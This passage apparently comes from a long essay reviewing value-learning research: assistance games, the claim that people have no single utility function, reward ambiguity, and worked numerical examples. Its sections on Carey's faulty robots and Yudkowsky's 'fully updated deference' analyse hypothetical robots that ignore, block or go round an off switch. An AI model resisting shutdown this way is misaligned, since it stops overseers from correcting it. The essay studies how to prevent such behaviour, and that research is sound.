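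Christiano thinks that narrow learning could go further than it seems. People have some fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and learning more about the world and about what they want. A machine could pursue these as cleverly as it can without having to work out people's final goals. It could also help people think by correcting mistakes in their reasoning that they would recognise as mistakes, while leaving the conclusions to them. People with good assistants might also make very sophisticated plans themselves.

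This proposal is attractive, but Christiano acknowledges that the machine would need a robust idea of "meaningful control", which is not a simple concept. He also says it isn't clear that anything short of the most ambitious approach can solve the problem people ultimately care about, because a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah raises the economic concern that if safe methods can't exceed human performance, developers will probably use unsafe ones that do. He also defines narrow learning as carrying no expectation that it will work in novel circumstances.

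### A smaller problem to correct

The remaining reply is that somebody does have to write an assumption, but the designer has still made progress. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader suggests that specifying a goal through data will fail in the same way as writing it by hand. He imagines the defence that "learn it from what people do" is a short instruction that points to a huge amount of information. He objects that the instruction isn't short, because somebody has to say what counts as the human, what to do when people contradict themselves, and which of the many goals that fit the data is the right one. Shah largely agrees with him.

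Still, a model of mistakes applies to far more situations than an entry in a list of goals. The assumption that people in a hurry skip chores they care about applies to the crumbs, the dishes and the plants. It is also easier to repair. If the designer corrects the assumption, the machine can use it to reinterpret everything it has recorded, whereas finding an error in one handwritten goal doesn't show whether the others are wrong. Researchers can also test a model of mistakes on people whose goals they already know.

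Another commenter proposes that the machine first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, and then learn their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replies that this too contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thinks it is better than most such models, though it could still be false, since people who say they want no manipulation might be better off if the machine argued with them about their values. But he thinks the result could be close enough to lead to a great future.

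Suppose, using invented figures, that a household's wishes come to 200 separate entries, and a designer who writes them by hand has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The designer then has an 87% chance of making at least one error and makes two on average. If the designer instead writes a single human model, which has a 20% chance of being wrong and distorts all 200 learned entries if it is, the chance of any error falls to 20%, but the average number of errors rises to 40.

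The single assumption is much better if Soares is right that one wrong entry can ruin almost everything, but the handwritten list is better if a household can live with two or three errors. Christiano would no doubt put the chance of a wrong human model far above 20%, and at 87% or more the learner has no advantage in either case. A wrong model can also predict the household's behaviour perfectly well, as the degenerate readings do, so the designer may not discover the error until somebody objects to what the machine has done.

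## The objection that people have no single utility function to learn

A better model of human error would do much to answer Armstrong, Mindermann and Christiano, but it would not answer the more basic objection that people have no utility function behind their errors for a machine to learn. Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), with funding from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants.

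The objection combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. People's choices break the rules that would guarantee they have a utility function. People can't rank some of their values against each other. Their preferences change, and partly form while somebody is asking about them. What people prefer doesn't settle what a machine ought to do.

### Choices that no utility function fits

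In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among gambles amount to a utility function if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity.* Preferences vary smoothly as the probabilities change.
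- *Independence.* Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which one the person prefers.

People regularly break the last of these. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed £30 to an 80% chance of £40, but prefers a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the preference shouldn't change. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u(£30) > 0.8 × u(£40). The second requires 0.2 × u(£40) > 0.25 × u(£30), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 × u(£40) > u(£30). No utility function satisfies both. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe choices like these.

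Sotala thinks this is the best-known problem with utility functions but far from the most serious. A defender can call one of the two choices a mistake and leave the human model to account for it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a principled way to do this, by modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and thought. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. They think this might also exclude the degenerate readings that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann, because a person who always does what they want least isn't using limited thought sensibly. But the defence assumes that someone who thought for long enough would satisfy all four conditions, which is doubtful for the completeness condition.

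### Values that people can't rank

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this argument to AI alignment. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for people's values to find.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedoms. This person may prefer neither option, yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, the person would move once wages in the second country rose a little and censorship eased a little. Someone who can't rank the options would probably still be unable to choose after those improvements.

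No utility function describes this person's preferences among Stay, Move and Improved Move. If the function gives Stay a higher number than Move, it implies a preference for Stay over Move that the person doesn't have. Otherwise, Move's number is at least as high as Stay's, and Improved Move's is higher still, so the function implies a preference for Improved Move over Stay that the person doesn't have either.

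A machine that accepts only utility functions will therefore misread the person, however carefully it learns. Suppose it asks about each pair 100 times and requires an answer each time. The person always picks Improved Move over Move, and otherwise picks each option half the time. If the machine assumes Boltzmann rationality, the utilities that make these answers most probable are about −0.76 for Move, 0 for Stay and 0.76 for Improved Move.

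| Pair | How often the person picks the first option | What the fitted function predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay or Move | 50% | 68% |
| Improved Move or Stay | 50% | 68% |
| Improved Move or Move | 100% | 82% |

A machine acting on these numbers would keep the person at home, then send them abroad as soon as wages rose a little and censorship eased a little. More answers in the same proportions would not change the numbers, but would increase the machine's confidence in them.

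One could reply that the person is irrational, because others could exploit the gap in their ranking. Someone who swaps Improved Move for Stay, and then Stay for Move, ends up with Move, which is worse than what they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the person needs only one extra rule, which is never to accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. The rule blocks the second swap. If that is right, rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and thinking longer won't necessarily produce one.

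Russell's answer to mistakes about the goal, which is to keep the machine uncertain, doesn't help here. Spizzirri grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other methods, but objects that they can represent uncertainty only about which utility function a person has, not about whether the person has one. The learner's probabilities for the candidate functions always add up to 1, so evidence can shift probability among them but never to the possibility that the person has no utility function. The designer can't simply add "no utility function" to the list, because Dewey's formula requires a score from every candidate and this one gives none.

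Spizzirri concludes too quickly from Berlin's view that the true utility function doesn't exist. Berlin's pluralism is influential but contested, and a person might be unable to rank two options that do have a correct ranking. But even if a correct ranking exists, gaps in people's own rankings cause most of the trouble for a machine that learns from people, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps.

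### Preferences that change or form during the asking

Even a complete ranking of a person's preferences might change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences shift when people learn new facts, get used to whatever is available to them, or deliberately take up an art form to learn to appreciate it.

Preferences that change because a person learns new facts cause the least difficulty. A machine can aim for what the person would want if better informed, so it might stop using a floor cleaner that the owner doesn't know is poisonous to the cat. This doesn't work when the later preferences are different but no better informed, as when someone adapts to an oppressive household and stops wanting to leave it. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves requires somebody to choose weights. Serving only the current preferences carries the danger Soares described,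 that the machine will make the person easier to please.

The order of the questions can matter too. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks people faced with a dilemma go over it until one side feels right. Sotala suggests that the intuitions on the losing side may then weaken and count for less in the next dilemma. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to put a camera in her elderly father's room and whether to stop him driving. Both decisions set his safety against his independence. If she considers the camera first and safety narrowly wins, his independence may carry less weight when she turns to the car, so safety may win again. If she starts with the car and independence wins, she may then reject the camera. A machine learning her values would have to ask about one decision first, and that choice could affect her answers.

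*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, so preferences measured at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term values. If a system is judged only by how well it satisfies preferences, one that talks people into wanting whatever it provides can score the same as one that lets them make up their own minds.

Sotala suggests that if a person's values could settle into any of several sets, a machine might nudge them towards the one that is easiest to satisfy, but only if the person's existing values approve of the nudging. Without that condition, the machine would be engaging in Petersen's thinkful wishing, except that it would be changing the person's values instead of its own idea of the goal. To meet the condition, the machine must already have learned the existing values correctly.

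### Sotala's alternative definition

Sotala's main objection is that a utility function represents what people prefer but not why. For example, American law used to hold that landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, that would have made every flight a trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had recorded only the preference for unlimited ownership couldn't have reached this result, because it would have needed to know what ownership was for and that landowners would lose little.

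Behaviour can also conflict with what a person wants. In an experiment called Less Is More, children get the treats on the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and receive two, although they understand the rule. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. There is evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and Sotala thinks what people like matters more than what they merely crave.

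Sotala's alternative borrows the idea of value from reinforcement learning, where a situation's value is the reward an agent can expect from there on. He proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which people have received rewards, so that they come to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores this value partly as *affect*, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. Someone attacked on a street may come to feel afraid at the thought of walking there, much as a reinforcement learner lowers its value estimate for situations that lead to a bad one.

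A value learner built on this definition would first learn what a person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could predict how rewarding the person would find life in those circumstances, and so how they would come to value it.

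This gives a machine more information than a list of choices would, and it allows for changing values. But Sotala admits that his framework is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. His definition may also be too broad, since it lets any concept be a value, including a racist's disgust at his neighbours.

### What people prefer and what a machine should do

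Even if a machine knew exactly what everyone preferred, it wouldn't follow that it should satisfy those preferences. Under Russell's first principle, it should, but that principle is a moral position, and a user who asks in anger for help hurting someone is an obvious counterexample. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but barely addresses which ones are acceptable.

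Spizzirri traces the difficulty to the data. When someone picks one of two answers from a chatbot, the choice may reflect a deep commitment, a passing whim, a wish to fit in, a misunderstanding, or a plan to influence the chatbot's later behavior. The recorded choice is the same in each case. A perfect model of the person could distinguish these cases, but it couldn't show that the deep commitment was a good one.

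A designer could add a normative assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, but Spizzirri argues that this kind of step moves the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. Asking people which of their preferences should count doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers also express values, which can conflict too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to a system's role. A good assistant admits what it doesn't know about the user, leaves the hardest choices to them, puts their values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. The proposal resembles the 2015 research priorities' near-term plan of deciding what good behaviour means one application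 at a time. It also shares that plan's drawback, because somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and the role covers almost everything.

### Utility functions for small tasks

Utility functions can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people willingly trade their values off against each other in narrow settings. A grocery shopper can weigh quality against cost, and a traveler can weigh time against comfort. A single score describes those preferences reasonably well, and a system that does only that task can do limited damage if the score is slightly wrong. The Minecraft assistant is a good example, since a house plan leaves few deep values to balance. Spizzirri also thinks fixed goals are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor.

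Combining many small tasks brings the problem back. Suppose a general assistant scores 9 points on a typical shopping request and 4 on a dispute with a landlord. If it adds up its points across all requests, it can raise its total by steering the user towards shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the assistant complete preferences within each task and none between tasks, so that it has no reason to favour one task over another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

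### An assistance game with incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the assistance game but drop the assumption that the human can rank all the options. They first show that people who are forced to choose can give inconsistent answers. Suppose the person considering emigration scores Stay at 10 for freedom and 2 for security, and Move at 2 for freedom and 10 for security. To choose, the person has to weight the two scores, and the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. With 60% on freedom, Stay gets 6.8 and Move gets 5.2. With 40% on freedom, the totals swap and the person chooses Move. If one option is better on both scores, the person always chooses it.

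This rational person looks error-prone to the machine, particularly on the hardest questions. That weakens the argument from the off-switch game, where a robot's incentive to defer depends on how reliable it estimates the human to be. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot certain of an error-prone human's utility never does best by deferring. In their 1,000 simulations with noisy preference data, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. They consider current alignment practice flawed from the start because it generally makes raters pick a winner.

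Their alternative lets the human answer that neither option is better. The robot then learns several utility functions and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. In a small demonstration with two hidden functions and 100 recorded choices, the method recovered both, apart from differences of scale that don't affect any choice. If the human is rational, no action beats deferring to the human on all the utility functions, which restores most of the original result. The guarantee is slightly weaker, though, because an action that beats deferring on one function and loses on another is incomparable with it.

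Spizzirri objects that a machine using methods of this kind eventually has to act. It can weight the scores after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which he thinks won't scale. Benavoli and colleagues mostly have the machine ask, and the person in their method keeps things as they are unless the new option is clearly better. This seems right for emigration, since a good assistant shouldn't decide that for anyone. But the rule favours the status quo, and the person may lose a job offer abroad while the robot waits. How often the robot must ask probably depends on how many everyday decisions involve a real conflict of values, which the simulations don't measure.

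### Whose preferences

Assistance games usually model one human, though most real systems serve many. The usual theoretical way to combine many people's preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone has a utility function and the same beliefs, and the machine also maximises expected utility and respects any preference that everyone holds, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it assumes that each person has a utility function, which this objection puts in doubt.

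Suppose a robot vacuuming at seven in the morning is worth 1 point to each of two housemates, but costs a third, who works nights, 5 points. The equally weighted sum is −3, so by that measure the robot should wait. A vote would go two to one in favour of vacuuming. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF with many raters amounts to a voting rule that counts how each rater ranks the options but ignores how strongly they feel, so it would favour vacuuming too.

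They suggest giving more say to the people a decision affects most, or having everyone concerned agree on standards for each kind of system. The night worker would do better under either arrangement, but the designer, or whoever oversees the designer, would still have to decide who counts as affected.

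## Does evidence correct a wrong starting assumption?

Even if people do have stable goals that a utility function can describe, contrary to the last objection, the designer of a value learner still has to supply a list of candidate goals and a prior for each. Supporters can answer that evidence from people's behaviour will correct bad starting assumptions. It does correct some. The dispute is about the ones it can't correct, and about whether a machine that starts with a bad assumption will still let people switch it off.

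### Unlikely goals and missing goals

The robot vacuum cleaner started with a probability of only 0.1 that its owner wanted a clean floor (C) rather than as much dirt collected as possible (D). Each time it sees crumbs go into the bin, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C against D by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

| Times the owner used the bin | Odds of C against D | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
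| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |

The robot can also recover from a much worse prior. If it gave C one chance in a million, ten uses of the bin would bring the odds to about even. This would take around 17 observations, because an owner who wants a clean floor skips the bin one time in five, and each skip cancels one use. The robot would keep dumping dirt in the meantime, which is tolerable for a vacuum cleaner but less so for a machine that can do something irreversible on its first day.

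Suppose the owner mainly wants quiet while the baby sleeps, and the designer never thought of that. Quiet then has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The owner sweeps by hand at nap time because the vacuum cleaner is noisy, but the robot treats this as evidence for C. After ten uses of the bin, the odds of C against D are over 116,000 to 1, and the robot vacuums while the baby sleeps.

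The owner then switches it off. Neither C nor D predicts this, so suppose each gives it a probability of 0.01. The odds between C and D don't change, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and both predicted the event equally badly. More data would concentrate the probability on whichever listed goal best predicts the owner's behavior. The robot would end up almost certain of that goal, just as it would if the right goal had been on the list, so the designer couldn't tell from its confidence that the right goal was missing.

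### Goals that evidence can't separate

Two goals on the list can also predict exactly the same behaviour, in which case no observation changes their relative probability from what the prior set. Armstrong and Mindermann produced ties like this by varying the assumption about how rational the person is. Ties remain even when the learner knows exactly how the person turns goals into actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

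Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person, some changes to the reward function would leave the person's behaviour the same. For a perfectly rational person, these are the changes that keep the same actions best in every situation. A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals more about the reward function, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that action was, but two kinds of change would still not affect the behaviour.

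One is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. Someone who enters and leaves on the next step gains a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and a longer stay also adds up to 0. The extra rewards therefore never make one route better than another.

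The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose mopping leaves the owner's floor dry half the time and wet the other half, and sweeping is always worth 3.

| What the owner might want | Dry floor | Wet floor | Mopping in this kitchen | Mopping in a damp kitchen, wet 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A dry floor | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
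| A wet floor | 0 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |

Only the average affects an owner's choice, so all three owners mop equally often in this kitchen. No amount of watching them there would tell them apart. In a damp kitchen, the owner who wants a dry floor would sweep, while the other two would mop.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a new environment responds to an action differently from the old one, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old evidence and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do here. They also show that most ties are harmless if the robot only has to act well in the environment where it learned. For example, all three rewards in the table recommend mopping in the original kitchen. The problem grows as the two environments differ more, which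 is a concern for very capable machines because they could bring about situations in which nobody has ever acted.

Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour leaves far fewer ties, and it works better if people make mistakes. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time shows that it is better by one unit on the Boltzmann model's scale, while someone who always picks it shows only which option is better. But this inference requires the mistakes to follow the model's assumed pattern exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data rarely do.

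A person's behaviour can fit several hypotheses about their beliefs equally well, just as it can for their rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which people watch an AI system whose utility they already know and try to predict what it will do elsewhere. In its example, a medical system has learned the effects of two treatments, and doctors then use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug has raised to a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has seen and done. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. Observers can't tell which model the system holds, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. A value learner watching a human doctor would have the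 same difficulty.

### What more varied evidence can do

One remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. An owner who sweeps in a damp kitchen almost certainly wants a dry floor. Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to tell apart goals that explain the person's behavior equally well in just one. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment to watch next by estimating where it would learn the most.

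In one test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. In another test, the researchers tried the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. After 100 demonstrations across a varied set of environments, the learner's worst shortfall from the best possible score was about 0.03, compared with 0.18 for a learner that had watched the expert in only one environment.

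Their guarantee for a new environment has, roughly, the form

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{c}{N} + b$$

where *N* is the number of demonstrations and *c* depends mostly on how complex the reward is. The term *b* measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term and do nothing to *b*. The experts were also programs that behaved exactly as the learner assumed, in small environments, so real people would probably be harder to learn from.

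If no further evidence is available, the robot can at least choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the evidence and pick the option whose worst possible loss across all of them is smallest. They also report that loss, so the designer knows how much is at stake. In a toy experiment, a simulated person, Alice, preferred one plan to another with a strength of 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the strength to between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm answered 0.2, the midpoint, with an error of at most 0.82, while a method that picked any fitting reward function could have been wrong by 1.64. The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback didn't establish which plan Alice preferred.

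The cautious choice still depends on which rewards are in the set. If the robot in the damp kitchen considers only the first two owners in the table, mopping could lose up to 2.2 points and sweeping up to 1, so it sweeps. If it also considers the owner who likes wet floors, sweeping could lose up to 4.2 points, so it mops. The method also assumes that the set contains the true reward, so it doesn't help the owner who wants quiet, whose reward is not in the set.

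### Carey's faulty robots

A robot with a wrong list might still be safe if people could switch it off. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot uncertain about its goal has a reason to allow this, because the person's decision is evidence about that goal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested that reasoning on robots whose programmers had made a mistake.

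In Carey's games, a person advises a robot, which then does whatever it calculates is best for the person. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. Nine robots in ten use this formula, but the tenth has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

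The faulty robot is uncertain, as Russell recommends, but about the wrong thing. It rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the value of θ, so no advice can change its choice. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty, θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the other outcomes can make up. Carey then adds an off switch that the robot reaches after choosing the risky action, and tries to make the switch work.

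| What the designer adds | The assumption that fails | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that the robot may ignore | An order to stop tells the robot about its goal | Carries on | Negative |
| A fixed rule that makes the robot obey the switch | None | Stops | 0.9 |
| The same rule, with a way round the switch | The robot has to pass the switch | Goes round it | Negative |
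| The rule and a large reward for stopping | Only a faulty robot will want to stop | Stops, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| The rule and a reward for stopping equal to what the robot expects from carrying on, where going round costs a little | None | Stops | Positive |
| The same reward, where going round gains a little | Avoiding the switch has a cost | Goes round it | Negative |

When the faulty robot is allowed to ignore the switch, it expects to score 28 points on average by carrying on and none by stopping. By its formula, no sensible person would order a shutdown, so it treats the order as one of the occasional random mistakes it expects people to make. The vacuum cleaner made the same error with the owner who wanted quiet. Both robots go wrong because the possibilities they consider don't include the truth.

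The fixed rule solves this only as long as the robot can't bypass the switch. Carey thinks a robot could realistically gain a little by avoiding the switch, because it might find another use for the parts. Rewarding the robot exactly enough to make it indifferent doesn't help either, since it would then have no reason to choose either option.

Carey's numbers somewhat favor his argument. If fewer than about one robot in 17 were faulty, the first game would be worth playing even without a switch, but the faulty robots would behave just as badly. Carey's explanation is that the earlier theorems assume the robot draws correct conclusions about θ from the evidence, and a robot with a wrong formula doesn't. He expects similar results from a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate.

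*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should, under four conditions. The robot must have correctly worked out the hidden factor behind the person's decision, and it must control its own shutdown. The person must never order a shutdown when carrying on would have been better. The robot must also know everything the person has observed. Carey's faulty robot fails the first condition, and the third is hard for people to meet.

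### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a version in which a robot is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot could now guess between the other two, make half of each, or let the programmer switch it off. Of these, being switched off looks best to the robot if people, left to themselves, would achieve more than half of what it is aiming for. But Yudkowsky points out that the robot has a better option by its own standards, which is to block the switch, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make those.

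The pile-of-papers example from the off-switch game shows the effect. Waiting is worth 6 if the person never misjudges and 5 if they misjudge one time in ten. If the robot can instead block the switch and get a reliable answer from the owner's diary, with half a point deducted for doing so, that is worth 5.5. The robot still benefits from the information, but it no longer needs the person to have the final say.

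This would do little harm if the robot's list included the right goal, because the robot would end up doing what the owner wants, but it is dangerous if the list leaves that goal out. After ten uses of the bin, the vacuum cleaner is so sure of C that, by the rule from the off-switch game, it would defer only to an owner who makes fewer than one mistake in about 117,000 decisions. It loses its reason to defer as it becomes certain, even if it is wrong. It may resist being switched off even earlier, if it can foresee that it would otherwise learn the rest by itself.

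Russell objected to Yudkowsky's charge that learning just moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing a method for learning preferences is progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing a root. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would almost certainly be simpler than the preferences, but denied that the extra level helps with shutdown. Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, because it starts from a weak prior and converges gradually.

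Each side seems to be right about a different kind of robot. Evidence gradually corrects the robot that gave C one chance in a million, but not a robot whose list omits quiet or one that can't tell three kinds of mopper apart. Neither side has a way to check which kind a designer has built.

### Broader priors and "none of the above"

A longer list of possible goals can correct the mistake, but somebody has to think of the right goal and of what an owner who has it would do. If the designer had given quiet a prior of just 1%, and an owner who wants quiet switches off a noisy robot half the time, one switch-off would have raised the probability that the owner wants quiet to 34%, and a second to 96%. Carey considers it intractable to reason over all possible worlds and all possible values, so real designers would have to take shortcuts, each of which could leave something out. A longer list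 also contains more goals that fit the evidence equally well, such as a liking for wet floors.

The designer could instead reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose this option starts at 0.1% and makes only vague predictions, giving a probability of 0.25 both to the owner using the bin and to the owner switching the robot off. Ten ordinary uses of the bin push the option below one in ten million, because C predicted them much better. It then takes five switch-offs to bring the option back to roughly even odds. If the designer never lets it fall below 0.1%, two switch-offs raise it to 38% and a third raises it to 94%. The designer therefore has to keep this minimum permanently, which means deliberately breaking Bayes' rule.

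A "none of the above" option can't score outcomes, so it doesn't tell the system what to do. The designer has to add a separate instruction, such as stopping and handing control to the owner once that option's probability passes 10%. That might work well, but the safety then comes from the instruction, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a related check in 2017. Their robot obeys people for a set period, then tests whether its model would have predicted their orders. If the model did badly, the robot keeps obeying them permanently. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still do harm. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and it always performs the bad one. Because it records both as the same action, its predictions are perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down after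 it passes the test.

### Shutdown without uncertainty

Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a more detailed design along similar lines. The robot has separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. These five are added together, with deference weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the robot gains 44 for waiting and loses 44 for acting without permission. Waiting then scores 88 points higher on deference and at most 20 lower on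 the task, so the robot waits even if it is 99.999% sure of its plan, and its willingness to wait no longer depends on how much it has left to learn.

Nayebi proves that such a robot always waits in a one-round game, whatever mistakes people make, and extends the result to longer games with a bounded chance of failure. The bound assumes that the robot's learned utility functions are always close to the intended ones. A sign error like Carey's in the deference part would make the bound meaningless. Still, a designer is more likely to get "wait for permission" right than to list everything an owner might want.

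A robot that always waits for human approval would ask about trivial things, and a self-driving car built this way would obey a toddler. Nayebi also shows that a robot can accept every correction and still do more harm than good, so people have to order a shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse. If an attacker can alter the robot, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, although auditors can check whether it does so within a limited period.

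### What would settle it

Either of two proofs could settle the theoretical dispute about deference. The first would show that a robot whose list of possible goals omits the true one still obeys an order to stop, and gains nothing by avoiding the switch, as long as one small part of its code is correct. This proof would have to cover Carey's hardest game, in which going round the switch brings a small reward. The second would show that for every robot that maximises expected utility and has other ways to learn, some omission from its list would make it resist such an order. Yudkowsky's argument outlines this second proof, and Carey's games are examples of what it would predict.

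Researchers could run the experiment now, using the Minecraft assistant, whose prior covered only houses. They would give it users who want bridges, an off switch it can block, and a way to learn about the user without waiting for orders. They could compare the original assistant with one that has a broader prior, one with a permanent "none of the above" option, and one with a separate rule for deferring. If Yudkowsky is right, the original assistant will block the switch more often as it becomes surer of the wrong house. A good "none of the above" option would make the assistant hand over control early to people who want bridges without constantly bothering people who want houses.

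The most useful experiment on ties would use people instead of simulated experts. Researchers would learn each person's rewards in several settings and predict their choices in a new one, adding data until the predictions stopped improving. If the human model were accurate, the remaining error would be a rough estimate of *b* for real human goals.

The Minecraft test can only cover omissions that somebody has already thought of, because the experimenters have to choose which goal to leave out.

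## How much does a wrong model of human error matter?

Evidence can correct a bad prior over goals if the prior gives the right goal some probability, but it can't correct a wrong model of human error in the same way, because the learner uses that model to interpret the evidence.

Suppose the designer of the robot vacuum cleaner accidentally swaps two probabilities. An owner who wants a clean floor (C) puts crumbs in the bin 80% of the time, and one who wants as much dirt collected as possible (D) does so 20% of the time, but the designer enters 20% for C and 80% for D. The robot starts with even odds between C and D, and its owner wants a clean floor.

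| Times the owner used the bin | Probability of C, correct numbers | Probability of C, swapped numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The robot that gave C one chance in a million recovered after about 17 observations. The robot with the swapped numbers starts from a reasonable prior but gets worse as it observes more. After ten typical days, on which the owner uses the bin eight times and forgets it twice, it puts the odds at 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. Its predictions are still accurate, because the owner uses the bin exactly as often as the robot expects of someone who wants D, so a designer who checked them against the owner's behaviour would find nothing wrong.

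Designers are more likely to expect too much of people than to swap the numbers. Suppose the designer thinks that an owner who wants C forgets the bin only one time in a hundred, and that one who wants D uses it 40% of the time. Using the bin is still evidence for C under these numbers, but each use counts only about 2.5 to 1 in favour of C, while each forgotten day counts 60 to 1 against it. After ten typical days the odds are about 2.6 to 1 on D, and after a hundred they are about 12,000 to 1. This designer could at least notice the error, because the robot would expect an owner who wants D to use the bin 40% of the time and would see 80%.

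Smaller errors do little harm in this example. If the designer enters 70% and 30%, the robot learns more slowly but still becomes sure of C. It settles on the goal that best predicts the behaviour, and with only two candidates, a small error rarely changes which goal that is. The dispute is about learners that choose among many goals, where a small error might make a very different goal fit best.

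### How far people may stray from the model

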